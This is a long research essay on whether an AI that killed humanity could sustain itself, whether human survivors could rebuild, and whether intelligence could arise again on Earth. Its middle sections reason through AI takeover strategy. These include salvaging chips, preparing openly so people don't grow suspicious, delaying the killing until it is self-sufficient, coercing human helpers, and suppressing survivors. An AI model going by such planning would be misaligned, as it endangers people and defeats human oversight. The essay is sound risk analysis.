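The best measurements come from the Titan supercomputer. Min, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, analysed 19,319 of its GPUs, all installed before 2016. Over nearly seven years, 4,220 of them failed, or 22%. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses an average of 2.8 years before failure for the same machine and converts it into a loss of about 30% a year, a rate at which more than 80% would have failed within six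 years. That average may describe only the GPUs that failed. The 22% figure probably understates natural wear, because some GPUs were not in service for the whole period.

Suppose that nobody makes new processors, and that existing ones have a constant failure rate and a mean life of six years. The share still working after *t* years is then e^(−t/6). The right-hand column starts from a hypothetical stock of 100 million.

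| Years | Share still working | Number still working |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 37% | 37 million |
| 10 | 19% | 19 million |
| 20 | 3.6% | 3.6 million |
| 40 | 0.13% | 130,000 |
| 69 | 0.001% | 1,000 |

A stock of processors ten times as large would last only about 14 years longer, because it would shrink by 90% in that time.

The illustration assumes that 69% of processors fail in seven years, a higher rate than Titan's. Titan's failure rate also wasn't constant, because many of the failures came at around three and a half years. Both main types of failure were signs of faulty resistors on the circuit board, which a careful robot might be able to replace. An AI could also keep spares switched off until it needed them. But Titan ran for less than seven years, so its record doesn't show how a processor would fare after twenty or forty.

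### The argument that an AI would doom itself

Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* compares losing to a powerful AI with everyone on Earth falling over dead in the same second. AI Impacts replies that both sides can lose a conflict. It argues that if everyone died suddenly in a world like the present one, nobody would run the power plants or make new GPUs, so the AI would stop too.

An AI might work out how to do all these jobs itself. AI Impacts accepts this but says the AI couldn't be confident of success without trying. Dexterous hands wouldn't be enough, since most humans have them and still need years to learn a skilled trade. An AI that killed everyone first would be risking its future on skills it had never tested.

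An AI could practise beforehand, but people might notice, because making semiconductors or running its own grid is much easier to detect than lying about its goals. It could also force or persuade skilled workers to help until it had learned their jobs. AI Impacts thinks that would be difficult, because the AI would need the cooperation of many specific people in many countries.

Finally, an AI might not care whether it survived. AI Impacts says there would then be less reason to expect it to kill everyone. The usual argument is that an AI with long-term goals would seek power and resources to pursue them, but such an AI would also want to survive. The group does not rule out an AI that destroys itself along with humanity, since some humans commit murder-suicide.

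In a comment on the argument, a reader fairly criticizes AI Impacts for never seriously trying to solve the problem from the AI's side, and so missing obvious ways to make it easier. The commenter agrees that an AI would need people for some time, but thinks the interesting question is how long.

### Solar panels and salvage

The AI could make its problem much easier by needing less. Suppose everyone dies at once, but one AI as capable as a brilliant engineer is running on a single processor powered by a solar panel, and it controls two crude robots. The failure of the grid does not affect it. Whenever the robots find another processor and panel, it can run another copy of itself. If one robot breaks, the other can repair it. Solar panels can last thirty years, and there are processors in houses and data centres everywhere.

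The failure of the grid within days is no longer fatal to an AI in this position. Many home solar systems shut down when the grid does, but a good electrician could get round that with car batteries and spare parts. The salvaged chips need not be specialised. Fortune (2025) notes that even the graphics processors in games consoles could work for AI, and cites an analysis of networks that link unused chips in homes, offices and universities. These networks can be slower than a data centre but can cope better when some of the computers fail.

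The AI could also make chips without rebuilding the chip industry in its present form. The most advanced factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that are very hard to build. Electron beams can draw finer patterns with much simpler equipment, but they are too slow for profitable mass production. An AI with decades to spare and no competitors could make up for the slow speed by running warehouses full of these machines.

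The salvage story assumes that a brilliant AI fits on one processor, but the most capable systems of 2026 run on many linked processors. It also assumes that the robots keep working, but Lee describes prototypes that run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. If each robot works for three days and then needs four days of repairs by another robot, the pair will get nothing else done. Chips last for years, so the robots would probably fail first.

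If the robots did hold up, the AI would still have to start making new chips before its old ones failed. Suppose that took a million robots, which is an invented figure. Starting with two, the AI would have to double their number about 19 times. According to *The industrial explosion*, an essay on how fast automated industry could grow, the most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Nineteen doublings at that pace would take 114 years, but the stock in the table would be down to its last thousand processors after 69. *The industrial explosion* also estimates that fully automated industry could copy itself about once a year, which would shorten the 114 years to 19. Starting with 5,000 abandoned robots instead of two would take about 46 years at the slower pace and 8 at the faster one.

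AI Impacts is therefore right about an AI that depends on today's data centres and kills everyone without preparing. The salvage argument shows that the preparations could be much smaller than a complete replacement for human industry. A few buildings with their own power, a large store of chips and some robots that could reliably repair one another might give an AI decades to learn the rest.

### The replacement condition

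Salvage only postpones the problem. A machine economy lasts only if each productive unit makes, on average, more than one replacement for itself before it wears out. A unit here means a robot plus its share of the factories, mines and power plants it depends on. For example, if 1,000 units make an average of 0.9 replacements each, 349 are left after ten generations and five after fifty. With an average of 1.1, there are 2,594 after ten. An average of exactly one would keep the number steady only if no units were lost to accidents.

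The series *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how fast a fully automated economy could grow. It starts from US government tables of what each industry buys from every other, replaces all workers with robots and computers, and calculates how quickly the stock of equipment could reproduce itself after allowing for wear. With plants running around the clock, and with allowances for poorer ores, costlier energy and construction delays, the growth rate comes out at 0.59 a year. The economy would double every 1.2 years. If equipment lasted ten years on average, which is an assumption for illustration, each unit would make about seven replacements for itself:

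(0.59 + 0.10) ÷ 0.10 = 6.9

This is well above one, but the calculation assumes that machines can do every job. Binder argues that a few jobs they couldn't do would hardly slow growth. If humans still had to handle one task in twenty, production could grow twenty-fold before it needed more workers, because people freed from the other nineteen tasks could do the last one. That is a good argument about growth with people present, but if everyone were dead, nobody could do that last task. If it was the only way to make an essential part, the number of replacements would fall to zero once the stock of that part ran out.

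Intelligence alone would not let machines keep running without people. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that automating production far enough for machines to copy themselves would greatly raise growth, but automating research alone may not. Likewise, an AI could design an excellent chip factory but lack the means to build it.

### Robots and automated factories in 2026

Some physical work already needs few people. *The AI Industrial Explosion* reports that Amazon has more than a million mobile robots in its warehouses, that Waymo's driverless taxis operate in more than ten US cities, and that driverless haul trucks are increasingly common in mines. Companies have installed millions of industrial robot arms, and some factories run with nobody inside. But most of these arms repeat preprogrammed motions, and people still install and repair the equipment.

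Humanoid robots are at a much earlier stage. The Chinese company Unitree shipped more than 5,000 in 2025. Two American companies, Figure and 1X, have opened factories that could each make about 10,000 a year. Tesla promised 10,000 for 2025 but did not deliver them. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried 1X's robot, it loaded a dishwasher and folded laundry under a person's remote control. This is evidence that the robot's body can do this work, but not that AI can control it yet.

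*The AI Industrial Explosion* also divides up the work in an economy that exists only to build more machines:

| Type of work | Share of labour |
|---|---|
| Unnecessary, or possible for a remote worker | More than half |
| Driving or operating machines | 6% |
| Inspecting and reading instruments | 8% |
| Moving about and using hands | 33% |

About half of the hands-on work takes place in factories, where designers can remove most surprises. Another 32% is outdoors, and 18% is done by workers who mainly maintain and repair equipment. Repair is hard to automate because every breakdown is different and the faulty part is often hard to reach. Robots still struggle with floppy things such as cables, and with jobs that people do by touch in places they can't see. The series' guess is that if humanity had to automate everything now, it would fail at a few per cent of tasks.

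Its conclusion is still optimistic. People with split-hook prostheses farm, weld and work in construction, so a clever AI might manage with clumsy hands. Builders could also design new equipment for robots, with parts that slot into place and modules that a robot can swap whole. This argument is persuasive for new factories that people are alive to help build. Machines that outlasted people would be left with the old equipment, which has fasteners inside cabinets and connectors behind flanges, and would have nobody to ask for help.

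### Why Cotra and Lee disagree

Cotra calls AI systems self-sufficient if they have enough factories, mines, chip plants and robots to keep increasing their own numbers without any physical or mental work from people. To test for this, she imagines that a plague kills every human. Her definition is stricter than the one above, because machines that only replaced their losses would not meet it.

She thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and in her essay she says it might come within five. Lee's median estimate is fifty years. He gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years and a 10% to 20% chance of never happening.

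Cotra and Lee disagree partly about whether robots are limited mainly by their software or also by their hardware. Cotra suspects that software is the main problem. If so, better AI could make robots useful quickly, and companies already know how to manufacture the hardware. Lee thinks the hardware falls short as well. Human hands have a great many touch sensors, cuts heal, and a person can work for decades in varied conditions. A robot whose elbow motor wears out in a week could not replace a person, even with excellent software. Once a good robot exists, Lee expects it to take another ten to twenty years to produce 100 million or more that are cheap and easy to repair.

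Lee also expects people to keep doing the last 1% of each job, because companies will usually find it cheaper to buy a specialised machine for most of a task and hire a person for the rest, such as carrying parts to the machine or fixing it. Those people would be spread around the world. If a factory needs ore from a mine in Chile, for example, somebody has to be at that mine. Cotra replies that general-purpose robots could take on the remaining jobs all at about the same time, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing.

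They disagree about unwritten knowledge too. Cotra expects companies to train AI on the skills of chip workers, because the shortage of chips makes those skills valuable. If they don't, she thinks an AI that learned quickly could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee isn't sure that replacing the workers would speed up the factories much. Cotra also thinks very capable AIs might not need ordinary robots, because they could direct laboratory work to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks that could take decades.

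Some of Lee's evidence is more about business than about whether machines could survive without people. He notes that Starship's delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere six years earlier but have not, probably in part because the profits were small. He also expects driverless cars to need time for regulatory approval. Machines on their own would have no investors or regulators, but they would still have worn-out motors, clumsy hands and gaps in their knowledge. These are better reasons to think that self-sufficiency is far off. Lee and Cotra would both change their minds if the trends changed. Lee would watch the number, cost and repairability of humanoid robots, and Cotra would like someone to map the whole production chain and track how many people it still needs.

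### Reasons for an AI to wait

Cotra concludes that AIs would need to be self-sufficient before they killed the last human, or they would destroy themselves too. An AI that can plan therefore has a reason to wait, possibly for years. Binder estimates that if AI capable of all human cognitive work arrived today, the economy would need several years to double its physical output and about four years to double its electricity generation. Human workers would do much of the building in that time.

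An AI might be able to prepare openly. AI Impacts expects people to notice an AI that is learning to make chips and run power plants, but companies have commercial reasons to teach it those skills. Cotra thinks the AI industry will automate its own supply chain as fast as it can, and that regulation and other obstacles will delay this by no more than a couple of years once the technology works. People might then build everything an AI needed to survive without them and not find it suspicious.

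Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly take control of the world while they still relied on human physical labor, even if they had to wait until later to kill people. She and Lee discuss a halfway stage in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them what to do. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but that it would take tens of millions of people. Cotra thinks thousands might be enough if robots did nearly everything else. If so, an AI could rely on a small number of coerced or willing helpers, and its need for human labor would no longer protect everyone else.

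The reason to wait applies only to an AI that wants to keep running and judges its own abilities correctly. A system with no long-term goals might not care that its power was about to fail, and an overconfident one might wrongly expect to master chip-making in time. People who used AI to spread a disease might not think about the machines. In any of these cases, the data centres could shut down within days or weeks of the workers' deaths, and any survivors would also have to live without the grid.

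## Whether survivors could rebuild

To recover, people who outlived both the catastrophe and the machines would have to live on stored food until they could farm, stay numerous enough to have healthy children, preserve their knowledge, and industrialise again. Very few people have tried to estimate their chances. The main attempt is a pair of studies by Luisa Rodriguez, whose work the Forethought Foundation funded. One of her supervisors was Lewis Dartnell, who wrote *The Knowledge*, a book about rebuilding civilisation from scratch.

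### Three catastrophes

In the first study, Rodriguez assumes that civilisation has collapsed and asks whether everyone would then die within about a generation. By collapse she means that industrial farming, water, power, transport, communications and government produce little or nothing anywhere in the world for more than six months. She answers in words for three cases, and *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes* gives numbers to go with those answers.

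| Example | Killed at first | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction | In numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate pandemic | 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely | Below 0.01% |
| Large nuclear war | 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure, nuclear winter | Very unlikely | About 3% |
| Nuclear and biological war | 99.99% | 800,000 | The same, but more severe | Fairly unlikely | 10% to 30% |

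(One sentence in the study has "fairly likely" for the third case. This looks like a slip, because it contradicts her summary and her final judgement.)

Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, even without damage to infrastructure or the climate. She calls the study a first step and reports spending five to ten hours on how people would get food, water and power in the first case, and about an hour on each of several other parts. Her arguments therefore deserve more weight than her exact probabilities.

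### Living on what was left

After a collapse there would still be food in shops, fuel in tanks and medicine in pharmacies. Rodriguez uses Dartnell's term "grace period" for the time these supplies would last. The more people die at first, the longer it is. If half of humanity survived, she thinks the supplies would last several months to a year, and that violent competition for them would reduce the four billion survivors to between 10 and 100 million. If 800,000 survived, there would be enough of even the scarcest goods to last 50 years, but food spoils, petrol goes off after about five years and diesel after about ten.

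In the interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Rodriguez said that if half of humanity survived, supermarket food would last less than a week and grain would last a week or two. These figures are very rough.

One reader of the first study objected that its pandemic scenario wouldn't cause a collapse. If half the population died, there would be half as many people to feed, and the survivors would have the crops already in the ground, the better half of the land to farm, and about a billion cattle to eat. Another reader replied that workers might stay home for fear of infection, which would stop power stations and water plants just as surely as their deaths would. The first reader is more convincing about food, but nobody has seen how essential workers behave in a pandemic that kills half the population.

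Survivors could waste the grace period by fighting. Sociologists who study disasters mostly find that people cooperate afterwards, and looting is rare. The atomic bombs killed about a third of the people of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, yet trains were running on about the second day. But the survivors had help from the rest of Japan. Rodriguez accepts that people with no prospect of help might behave worse. She expects violence to fade once there is enough food for everyone still alive, since fighting would then be more dangerous than sharing. Several readers doubted this, because people also fight for revenge, for power, or from fear that the other side will attack first.

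### Growing food again

Most people in rich countries have never grown their own food, and groups without the right survival skills have fared badly in the past. The more than 100 men of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic despite plentiful supplies, though the Inuit lived well there. In Australia, Burke and Wills's party didn't know the local method of preparing nardoo, a plant that depletes the body of vitamin B1 unless it is prepared properly.

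Rodriguez expects survivors to do better. Between one and two billion people already live by subsistence farming, and she thinks at least 50 million of them would keep both their skills and their land after her first catastrophe. Other survivors would have books. She searched a popular survival handbook for the facts that would have saved the explorers and found nearly all of them, or close substitutes. She already knew what to look for, however, which makes the result less reassuring. Survivors would also have knives, lighters, tarpaulins and plastic bottles, so they could skip the hardest parts of living in the wild.

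Her second study summarises Dartnell's account of how to restart productive farming. Survivors who had lost their crops could look for seed in a seed vault. They could get potassium from wood ash and nitrogen from manure. Phosphorus is harder to get, but crushed bones contain it, and treating them with sulfuric acid makes it easier for plants to absorb. With crop rotation and simple machines, one farmer could feed five other people, freeing them to become smiths, teachers or doctors. Cuba is a smaller precedent, having spent years breeding oxen to pull ploughs after it lost its Soviet suppliers.

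A nuclear winter would make rebuilding much harder. Rodriguez expects farming would still be possible in some places, probably including New Zealand and Australia, and that the cold would last ten years at most. One reader pointed out that the crops best suited to a cold tropical climate mostly grow far away, so survivors in the tropics might not be able to get the seed.

### How few people would be enough

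A *minimum viable population* is the smallest number of people with enough genetic variety to repopulate the Earth. Rodriguez puts it at 100 to 1,000, provided there are enough of both sexes. Her main evidence is that some ten million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several inherited diseases, but their numbers have grown rapidly. She adds that a population below the minimum might still survive.

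This is good evidence about genes, but those 350 people could trade with much larger populations around them. An isolated village of 350 with the same genetic variety could still starve after two bad harvests.

Survivors might also be too scattered to find one another. If 800,000 people were spread evenly over the land in bands of ten, each band would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. Many would meet sooner at rivers, along roads or while scavenging in cities, and some could make contact by radio. Prisoners of war built receivers out of razor blades, pencils and tinfoil. The bands might avoid one another for fear of disease, but Rodriguez doubts that thousands of groups would all do so for a generation.

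Her strongest argument for survival is that a single success is enough. Suppose there are *n* groups, each with a probability *p* of dying out, and that what happens to one has no bearing on the others. Then the chance that all of them die out is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *pⁿ*. For 800,000 survivors this gives:

| How the survivors live | Each group 99% likely to die out | Each group 90% likely | Each group 80% likely |
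|---|---|---|---|
| 800 groups of 1,000 | 0.03% | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| 80 groups of 10,000 | 45% | 0.02% | Almost zero |
| 8 groups of 100,000 | 92% | 43% | 17% |

Rodriguez would go no higher than 90% for a group of 10,000 or 80% for a group of 100,000.

The result depends on the groups failing independently. An earthquake or a local drought fits that assumption well. But if there is also a 5% chance of something that kills every group at once, then with 80 groups that are each 90% likely to die out, the chance of extinction rises from about 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 20, and adding more groups would hardly reduce it. She acknowledges that links between the groups would make her figures too low.

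If the survivors got through those years, their numbers could recover surprisingly quickly. To grow from 800,000 to 8 billion, a population has to multiply by 10,000. The time this takes at a steady growth rate *g* is:

years = ln(10,000) ÷ ln(1 + *g*)

At 1% a year it takes about 930 years, and at 2% about 470. World population growth peaked at around 2.2% in the 1960s.

Farming societies have not usually kept up such growth rates. The world's population grew from perhaps ten million in 8000 BC to about a billion in 1800, an average of less than 0.05% a year. At 0.05%, the same recovery would take more than 18,000 years. Survivors with empty farmland and some knowledge of hygiene could multiply much faster than that at first, but they would eventually run short of food. Estimates of how many people subsistence farming could feed range from hundreds of millions to about three billion, so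 a return to eight billion would need industrial farming.

### What survivors would know

Most human knowledge could initially survive the deaths of most people. In the Wiblin and Harris interview, Rodriguez says that the most useful knowledge tends to be the most common. Brain surgeons are much rarer than general practitioners, but survivors could manage without brain surgery more easily than without knowing that germs cause disease. She tried to work out which essential skills might vanish and found that even if 99% of people died, many chemists with doctorates would remain. If 99.99% died, she thinks there might be nobody left who could do some essential jobs.

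The greater danger comes later, as each generation teaches the next. Most pupils are worse than their teacher. In a large population a few turn out better, so the skill survives or improves, but a small population may have no such pupil, and the skill then declines a little with each generation. Rodriguez mentions Polynesian islanders who lost the ability to build boats, and a group of Tasmanians who are said to have lost the ability to light fires. She also found technologies that people failed to copy even when they had examples. Roman concrete buildings stood for many centuries before anyone made comparable concrete again, in about 1800. During the Cold War, spies stole the plans for a missile technology that their own country then couldn't build. But societies that came across guns often learned quickly to make and improve them.

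The missile plans illustrate the difference between knowing facts and knowing how to do something. Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, compare this to the difference between recognising a bicycle and being able to ride one. A library could preserve the periodic table, the principles of crop rotation and the design of a steam engine, but survivors would still need a smith with enough practice to judge the heat of iron, and a workshop to build the engine in.

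Libraries would probably last long enough to be useful, provided someone could read the books. The world has about 120,000 libraries, according to the interview. Books can rot within years in hot, wet places but last for centuries in dry ones. Rodriguez estimates that at least dozens of libraries, and possibly hundreds, would survive even a very destructive war.

An offline language model, a chatbot that runs on a laptop without the internet, could make this knowledge much easier to use. A farmer could describe a sick cow or a failed batch of soap and get advice suited to the materials at hand, without knowing which book to open. But small models produce false statements that sound as confident as true ones, which could be dangerous in instructions for making sulfuric acid. A model also couldn't provide the missing tools or the years of practice.

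An AI model stored on a laptop would fail long before printed books did. Solar panels could power the laptop for decades, but batteries wear out within years, storage chips can lose their contents if left without power, and nobody could make replacements. The survivors' best plan might be to use the model heavily at the start, test its advice while trained people were still alive to correct it, and copy whatever worked onto paper.

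### A second industrial revolution

Rodriguez wrote her second study, *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?*, in 2019 and 2020 but never finished it. When she posted it more than two years later, she labelled it "outdated research" and warned that some parts were likely to be substantially wrong. Still, other researchers had already built on the draft, and it sets out the problem clearly.

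She considers a severe case in which people have lost farming as well as industry. Farming looks easy to regain, since people in several parts of the world began it independently once the climate settled after the last ice age. Industry is harder to judge because the industrial revolution happened only once. Some historians think Rome or China under the Song dynasty could have industrialised. Song China had blast furnaces, printing and water-powered textile machines before its growth stalled in the thirteenth century. Other historians think eighteenth-century Britain had a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages, educated inventors and a culture that rewarded them.

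To be cautious, Rodriguez adopts the second view and tries to estimate how rare the combination is. She treats industrialisation as equally likely to begin in any year. Her central range fits an average wait of 10,000 years from the start of farming, so the chance of having industrialised after *t* years is 1 − e^(−*t*/10,000). That gives a 5% chance of industrialising within about 500 years and a 95% chance within 30,000. In her pessimistic version, Britain was lucky to industrialise so soon and the average wait is 90,000 years.

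Survivors would have advantages that early farmers lacked: engines to take apart, refined metal, and the knowledge that flight, electricity and vaccines are possible. Rodriguez guesses that these would make them roughly 3 to 90 times as fast. That would shorten the 10,000-year wait to between 100 and 3,700 years, and the 90,000-year wait to between 1,000 and 33,000. There is no good way to test these multipliers, because we have only one example of an industrial revolution and none of a recovery from worldwide collapse.

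She estimates a 97% to 99.99% chance of eventual recovery by comparing these times with the risk of extinction from natural disasters. If disasters such as supervolcanoes have a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity each year, the risk over 33,000 years is just under 4%. Rodriguez assumed that people would industrialise if they survived long enough, but she has since become somewhat more worried that they might not. Her main reason is that extreme global warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures might not return to present levels for hundreds of thousands of years.

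She also expects a shortage of natural resources to slow recovery. Dartnell has raised this concern about coal and oil. People have already burned much of the fuel that was easiest to reach, and much of what remains needs deep mines or drilling rigs that only an industrial society can build. Some coal is still easy to reach, such as the thick seams near the surface in Wyoming, but it would help only people who could get to it.

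In the short term, a smaller population would have more fuel per person. One reader of the first study noted that if half of humanity died, the rest could keep only the best half of the oil wells running. That would work only while people could maintain the equipment. Later generations would rely on charcoal, wind and rivers. Small-scale hydropower needs surprisingly little equipment. During the war in Bosnia, people generated electricity by putting car engines into rivers. Smelting metal and firing cement take far more energy, and the forests needed for charcoal regrow slowly. Scrap would help, since melting old steel takes less energy than making steel from ore.

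The lack of coal could also weaken the incentive to build machines. On one account of British industrialisation, inventors built machines because labour was expensive and energy was cheap. Survivors would also be short of workers, but their energy would be expensive too, so a machine that saved labour by burning fuel might not be worth building. This makes a slow recovery more plausible than a quick one, but it doesn't show that recovery is impossible.

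### More than one collapse

A society that recovered could collapse again. To see what this does to its long-term chances, suppose that each technological society has a probability *s* of succeeding, which means reaching a condition in which collapse is no longer a serious danger. It has a probability *c* of collapsing first, and a collapsed society has a probability *r* of recovering. If every attempt has the same odds, the overall chance of success *P* is the chance of succeeding now plus the chance of collapsing, recovering and succeeding later:

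*P* = *s* + *crP*, so *P* = *s* ÷ (1 − *cr*)

With *s* = 0.5, *c* = 0.4 and *r* = 0.8, the overall chance of success is 0.5 ÷ 0.68, or about 0.74. Each attempt also has a 0.1 chance of permanent failure without a collapse, such as immediate extinction. If recovery were impossible, the overall chance of success would be 0.5, so the possibility of trying again adds about 24 percentage points.

Each attempt to rebuild might be harder than the last, because every society uses up fuel and ore. If the chance of recovery halves after each collapse, from 0.8 to 0.4 to 0.2 and so on, the total falls only to about 0.69. Few histories in this example involve more than one collapse, so the later odds have little effect. They would matter more if collapse were the usual result.

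*An improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes* uses separate states for preindustrial and early industrial societies. Early industrial societies have roughly the technology of the first industrial revolution but cannot yet do enough damage to set back their own development. This distinction is useful because a society with steam engines but no nuclear weapons or engineered diseases is safe from some of the worst dangers for a while.

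Blanco and colleagues simulate the timing of collapse and recovery in ten imagined futures for civilisation, running each one 200 times over 1,000 years. Technology grows a little each year while resources shrink. Civilisation collapses if resources run out or a random disaster strikes (their examples include AI misalignment). After a collapse, civilisation loses some of its technology, lies dormant for some years, and restarts with a fraction of its original resources.

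The future called Ouroboros, for example, starts with 800 units of resources and uses 1.3 a year, so they last about 615 years. After 70 dormant years it restarts with 35% of the original stock, or 280 units, which last another 215 years. After a second collapse and another 70 dormant years, about 29 active years remain in the millennium. Ouroboros is therefore active for about 86% of the millennium, close to the simulations' average of 87%.

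Seven of the ten futures collapse in every run, and they are active for between 38% and 91% of the time. In most of them, the largest effects come from how fast civilisation uses resources and what fraction it gets back after a collapse.

These results do not show that real collapses are likely or that real societies recover. Blanco and colleagues chose most of the values to suit the story of each future, and acknowledge that these are "not based on empirical observation". Their equations also restore some resources after every collapse, so a civilisation always recovers, which amounts to setting *r* to 1 in the formula above. The simulations are more useful for showing what a society could change to shorten its dormant periods, for instance by storing seeds and manuals.

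### If the danger does not end

Almost all of this work assumes that the disaster ends, as a nuclear winter would after about a decade, or a disease would once it could no longer spread. But an AI might still be running when survivors began to rebuild, and it might act against them.

That would undermine the argument from scattered groups. Droughts and earthquakes strike one region at a time, but an AI with working aircraft could look for every group on Earth. One reader of Rodriguez's first study thought most of the extinction risk from future weapons came from a war fought with vast arsenals, including billions of drones that hunted down survivors, even in bunkers. An AI could prevent recovery without hunting everyone down, by leaving farmers alone but destroying any power station or large workshop they built. Humanity would survive, but its permanent collapse would still be an existential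 catastrophe.

The length of time matters as much as the severity of the attacks. The table gives the chance of avoiding a fatal event over the shortest and longest times in Rodriguez's more hopeful range, assuming the danger is the same every year.

| Yearly chance of a fatal event | Chance of avoiding it for 100 years | Chance of avoiding it for 3,700 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 (her figure for nature) | 99.99% | 99.6% |
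| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 2.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | Almost zero |

If recovery took thousands of years and a hostile AI lasted that long, a yearly risk of only 1 in 1,000 would turn a near-certain recovery into an unlikely one. An AI that couldn't replace its own chips and robots would probably stop being a hazard after some decades, and people who stayed hidden until then would face much the same task as the survivors of a war. Rodriguez's reasoning applies fairly well to them, but not to people who share the planet with self-sufficient machines, because their recovery would depend on what the machines allowed.

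The danger could also return after the machines had stopped. Survivors' descendants who learned to make electricity from books might eventually learn to make computers and AI the same way. Suppose that advanced AI is very hard to handle, so that each attempt has a 0.1 chance of success and a 0.8 chance of collapse, and each collapse has a 0.8 chance of recovery. The formula gives an overall chance of success of 0.1 ÷ 0.36, or 28%. If the survivors learned enough from the first disaster to improve every later attempt to the earlier odds of 0.5 for success and 0.4 for collapse, the overall chance would be 57%.

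Survivors might not know what lesson to draw, since people who had seen only the blackout and the famine could blame a war or a disease. Even an accurate warning would have to remain intelligible for centuries, perhaps for thousands of years. Blanco and colleagues point out that researchers already study this problem for nuclear waste, where the message has to reach people who may share no language or institutions with those who buried it. Those researchers can at least put markers at the burial site, but there is no equivalent site for a warning about AI, which would have to reach people before they had rebuilt the technology.

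## Whether intelligence would arise again if people were gone

If no people survived, intelligence could still continue on Earth in machines that could sustain themselves without human help. It could also evolve again in another species, depending on which species survived and how long the planet stayed habitable.

### Machines as successors

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent machines would be humanity's offspring, inheriting human culture and then outgrowing it. On this view, the most important things about humanity are its knowledge and ways of thinking, which can pass to machines without genes.

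Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI by reward, similarly concludes that AI, or people enhanced by it, will inevitably succeed humanity as it is now. He argues from four premises: nobody can decide for humanity as a whole how AI should develop, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent agents tend to gain resources and power over time. He thinks people can choose to see this succession as an achievement.

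Even if all four steps are right, they support only a prediction, not a judgement that the result would be good. Moravec and Sutton are also writing about successors that grow out of a working civilisation. An AI that killed everyone in pursuit of a trivial goal would be intelligent, but it might preserve very little of what Moravec hoped to pass on.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes how machine successors could turn out badly even without a trivial goal. If digital minds compete, the most efficient designs will spread. Play, friendship, enjoyment and perhaps consciousness would then last only if they helped a mind do its job. Bostrom says the result could be a technologically advanced society with nobody in it to benefit, which he compares to a Disneyland without children. There is no agreed test for whether a machine has experiences, so an observer could establish that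 intelligence had outlived humanity without knowing whether any of it was conscious.

### Whether the machines would leave nature alone

Many people expect nature to recover once humans are gone, as forests might grow over cities after a nuclear war. Pessimists about AI reply that the machines would still be there, competing with plants and animals for sunlight and atoms. If the machines were building solar collectors in space, they would also have a reason to dig up the millions of tonnes of rock beneath each square metre of the Earth's surface.

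The main counterargument, which resembles Greenblatt's about people, is that an AI that cared even slightly about conservation could easily preserve one planet. But an AI with that much concern for living things would probably spare some people too. For nature to survive without humans, the AI might have to be too weak to take control without killing everyone, yet willing to leave the forests alone.

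Two people who argued online about whether nature would survive if AI killed every human both thought it unlikely. One put the chance below 0.1%, and the other put it at about 1%, rising to tens of per cent if a few humans were left. All of these are guesses about powerful machines that keep expanding. If the machines broke down within decades, any surviving plants and animals could go on evolving.

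### How long Earth stays habitable

The Sun is slowly getting brighter, and this will eventually end complex life on Earth. How it ends depends on weathering, in which rain reacts with rock and removes carbon dioxide from the air. If weathering speeds up a lot as the climate warms, it will keep the planet cool but leave plants without enough carbon dioxide. If it speeds up only a little, plants will have enough carbon dioxide but will eventually overheat.

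For three decades, most estimates gave land plants about another billion years or less. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (Graham, Halevy and Abbot, 2024) raised this to between 1.6 and 1.86 billion years, because recent data suggest that weathering responds only weakly to temperature. The paper also argues that plants can tolerate more heat than earlier studies assumed. One grass that grows near hot springs can stay healthy through weeks of exposure to 65°C for ten hours a day, with help from a virus-infected fungus.

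Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, used a more detailed climate model to work out the two extremes:

| Response of weathering to heat | What stops plants growing | Years left |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Carbon dioxide below 10 parts per million | 1.35 billion |
| Strong | Carbon dioxide below 1 part per million | 1.84 billion |
| Weak | Above 50°C, too hot for most land plants | 1.68 billion |
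| Weak | Above 65°C, too hot for all of them | 1.87 billion |

An astrobiologist not involved in the study told Live Science that these are "broad estimates" because nobody can predict how plants will adapt over billions of years (*Study suggests life on Earth has around 1.8 billion years left*). Weathering on the sea floor adds to the uncertainty. If it is strong, it could shorten the total by nearly 300 million years, though more than a billion years would probably remain, according to *Seafloor weathering and stochastic outgassing unlikely to significantly shorten the future lifespan* (2026).

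Large animals may have less time than plants. With carbon dioxide at today's level, Haqq-Misra and Wolf's model gives an average surface temperature of 36°C in 1.5 billion years, compared with 15°C now. Oxygen could run out sooner. *The future life span of Earth's oxygenated atmosphere* (2021) estimates it will stay above 1% of its present level for about 1.08 billion years, give or take 0.14 billion, and then fall sharply. That estimate assumes plants run short of carbon dioxide, so it may be too low if weathering responds only weakly to heat. A billion years is therefore a reasonable, fairly cautious figure for how long another technological species would have to evolve.

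### The hard-steps model

A billion years sounds like plenty, since the first animals appeared more recently than that. The best-known reason for doubt comes from the physicist Brandon Carter, who asked in 1983 why humans had appeared when they did. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, set out his reasoning. The Earth was about halfway through the Sun's ten-billion-year life. Carter considered three possibilities for how long evolution usually takes to produce intelligent observers:

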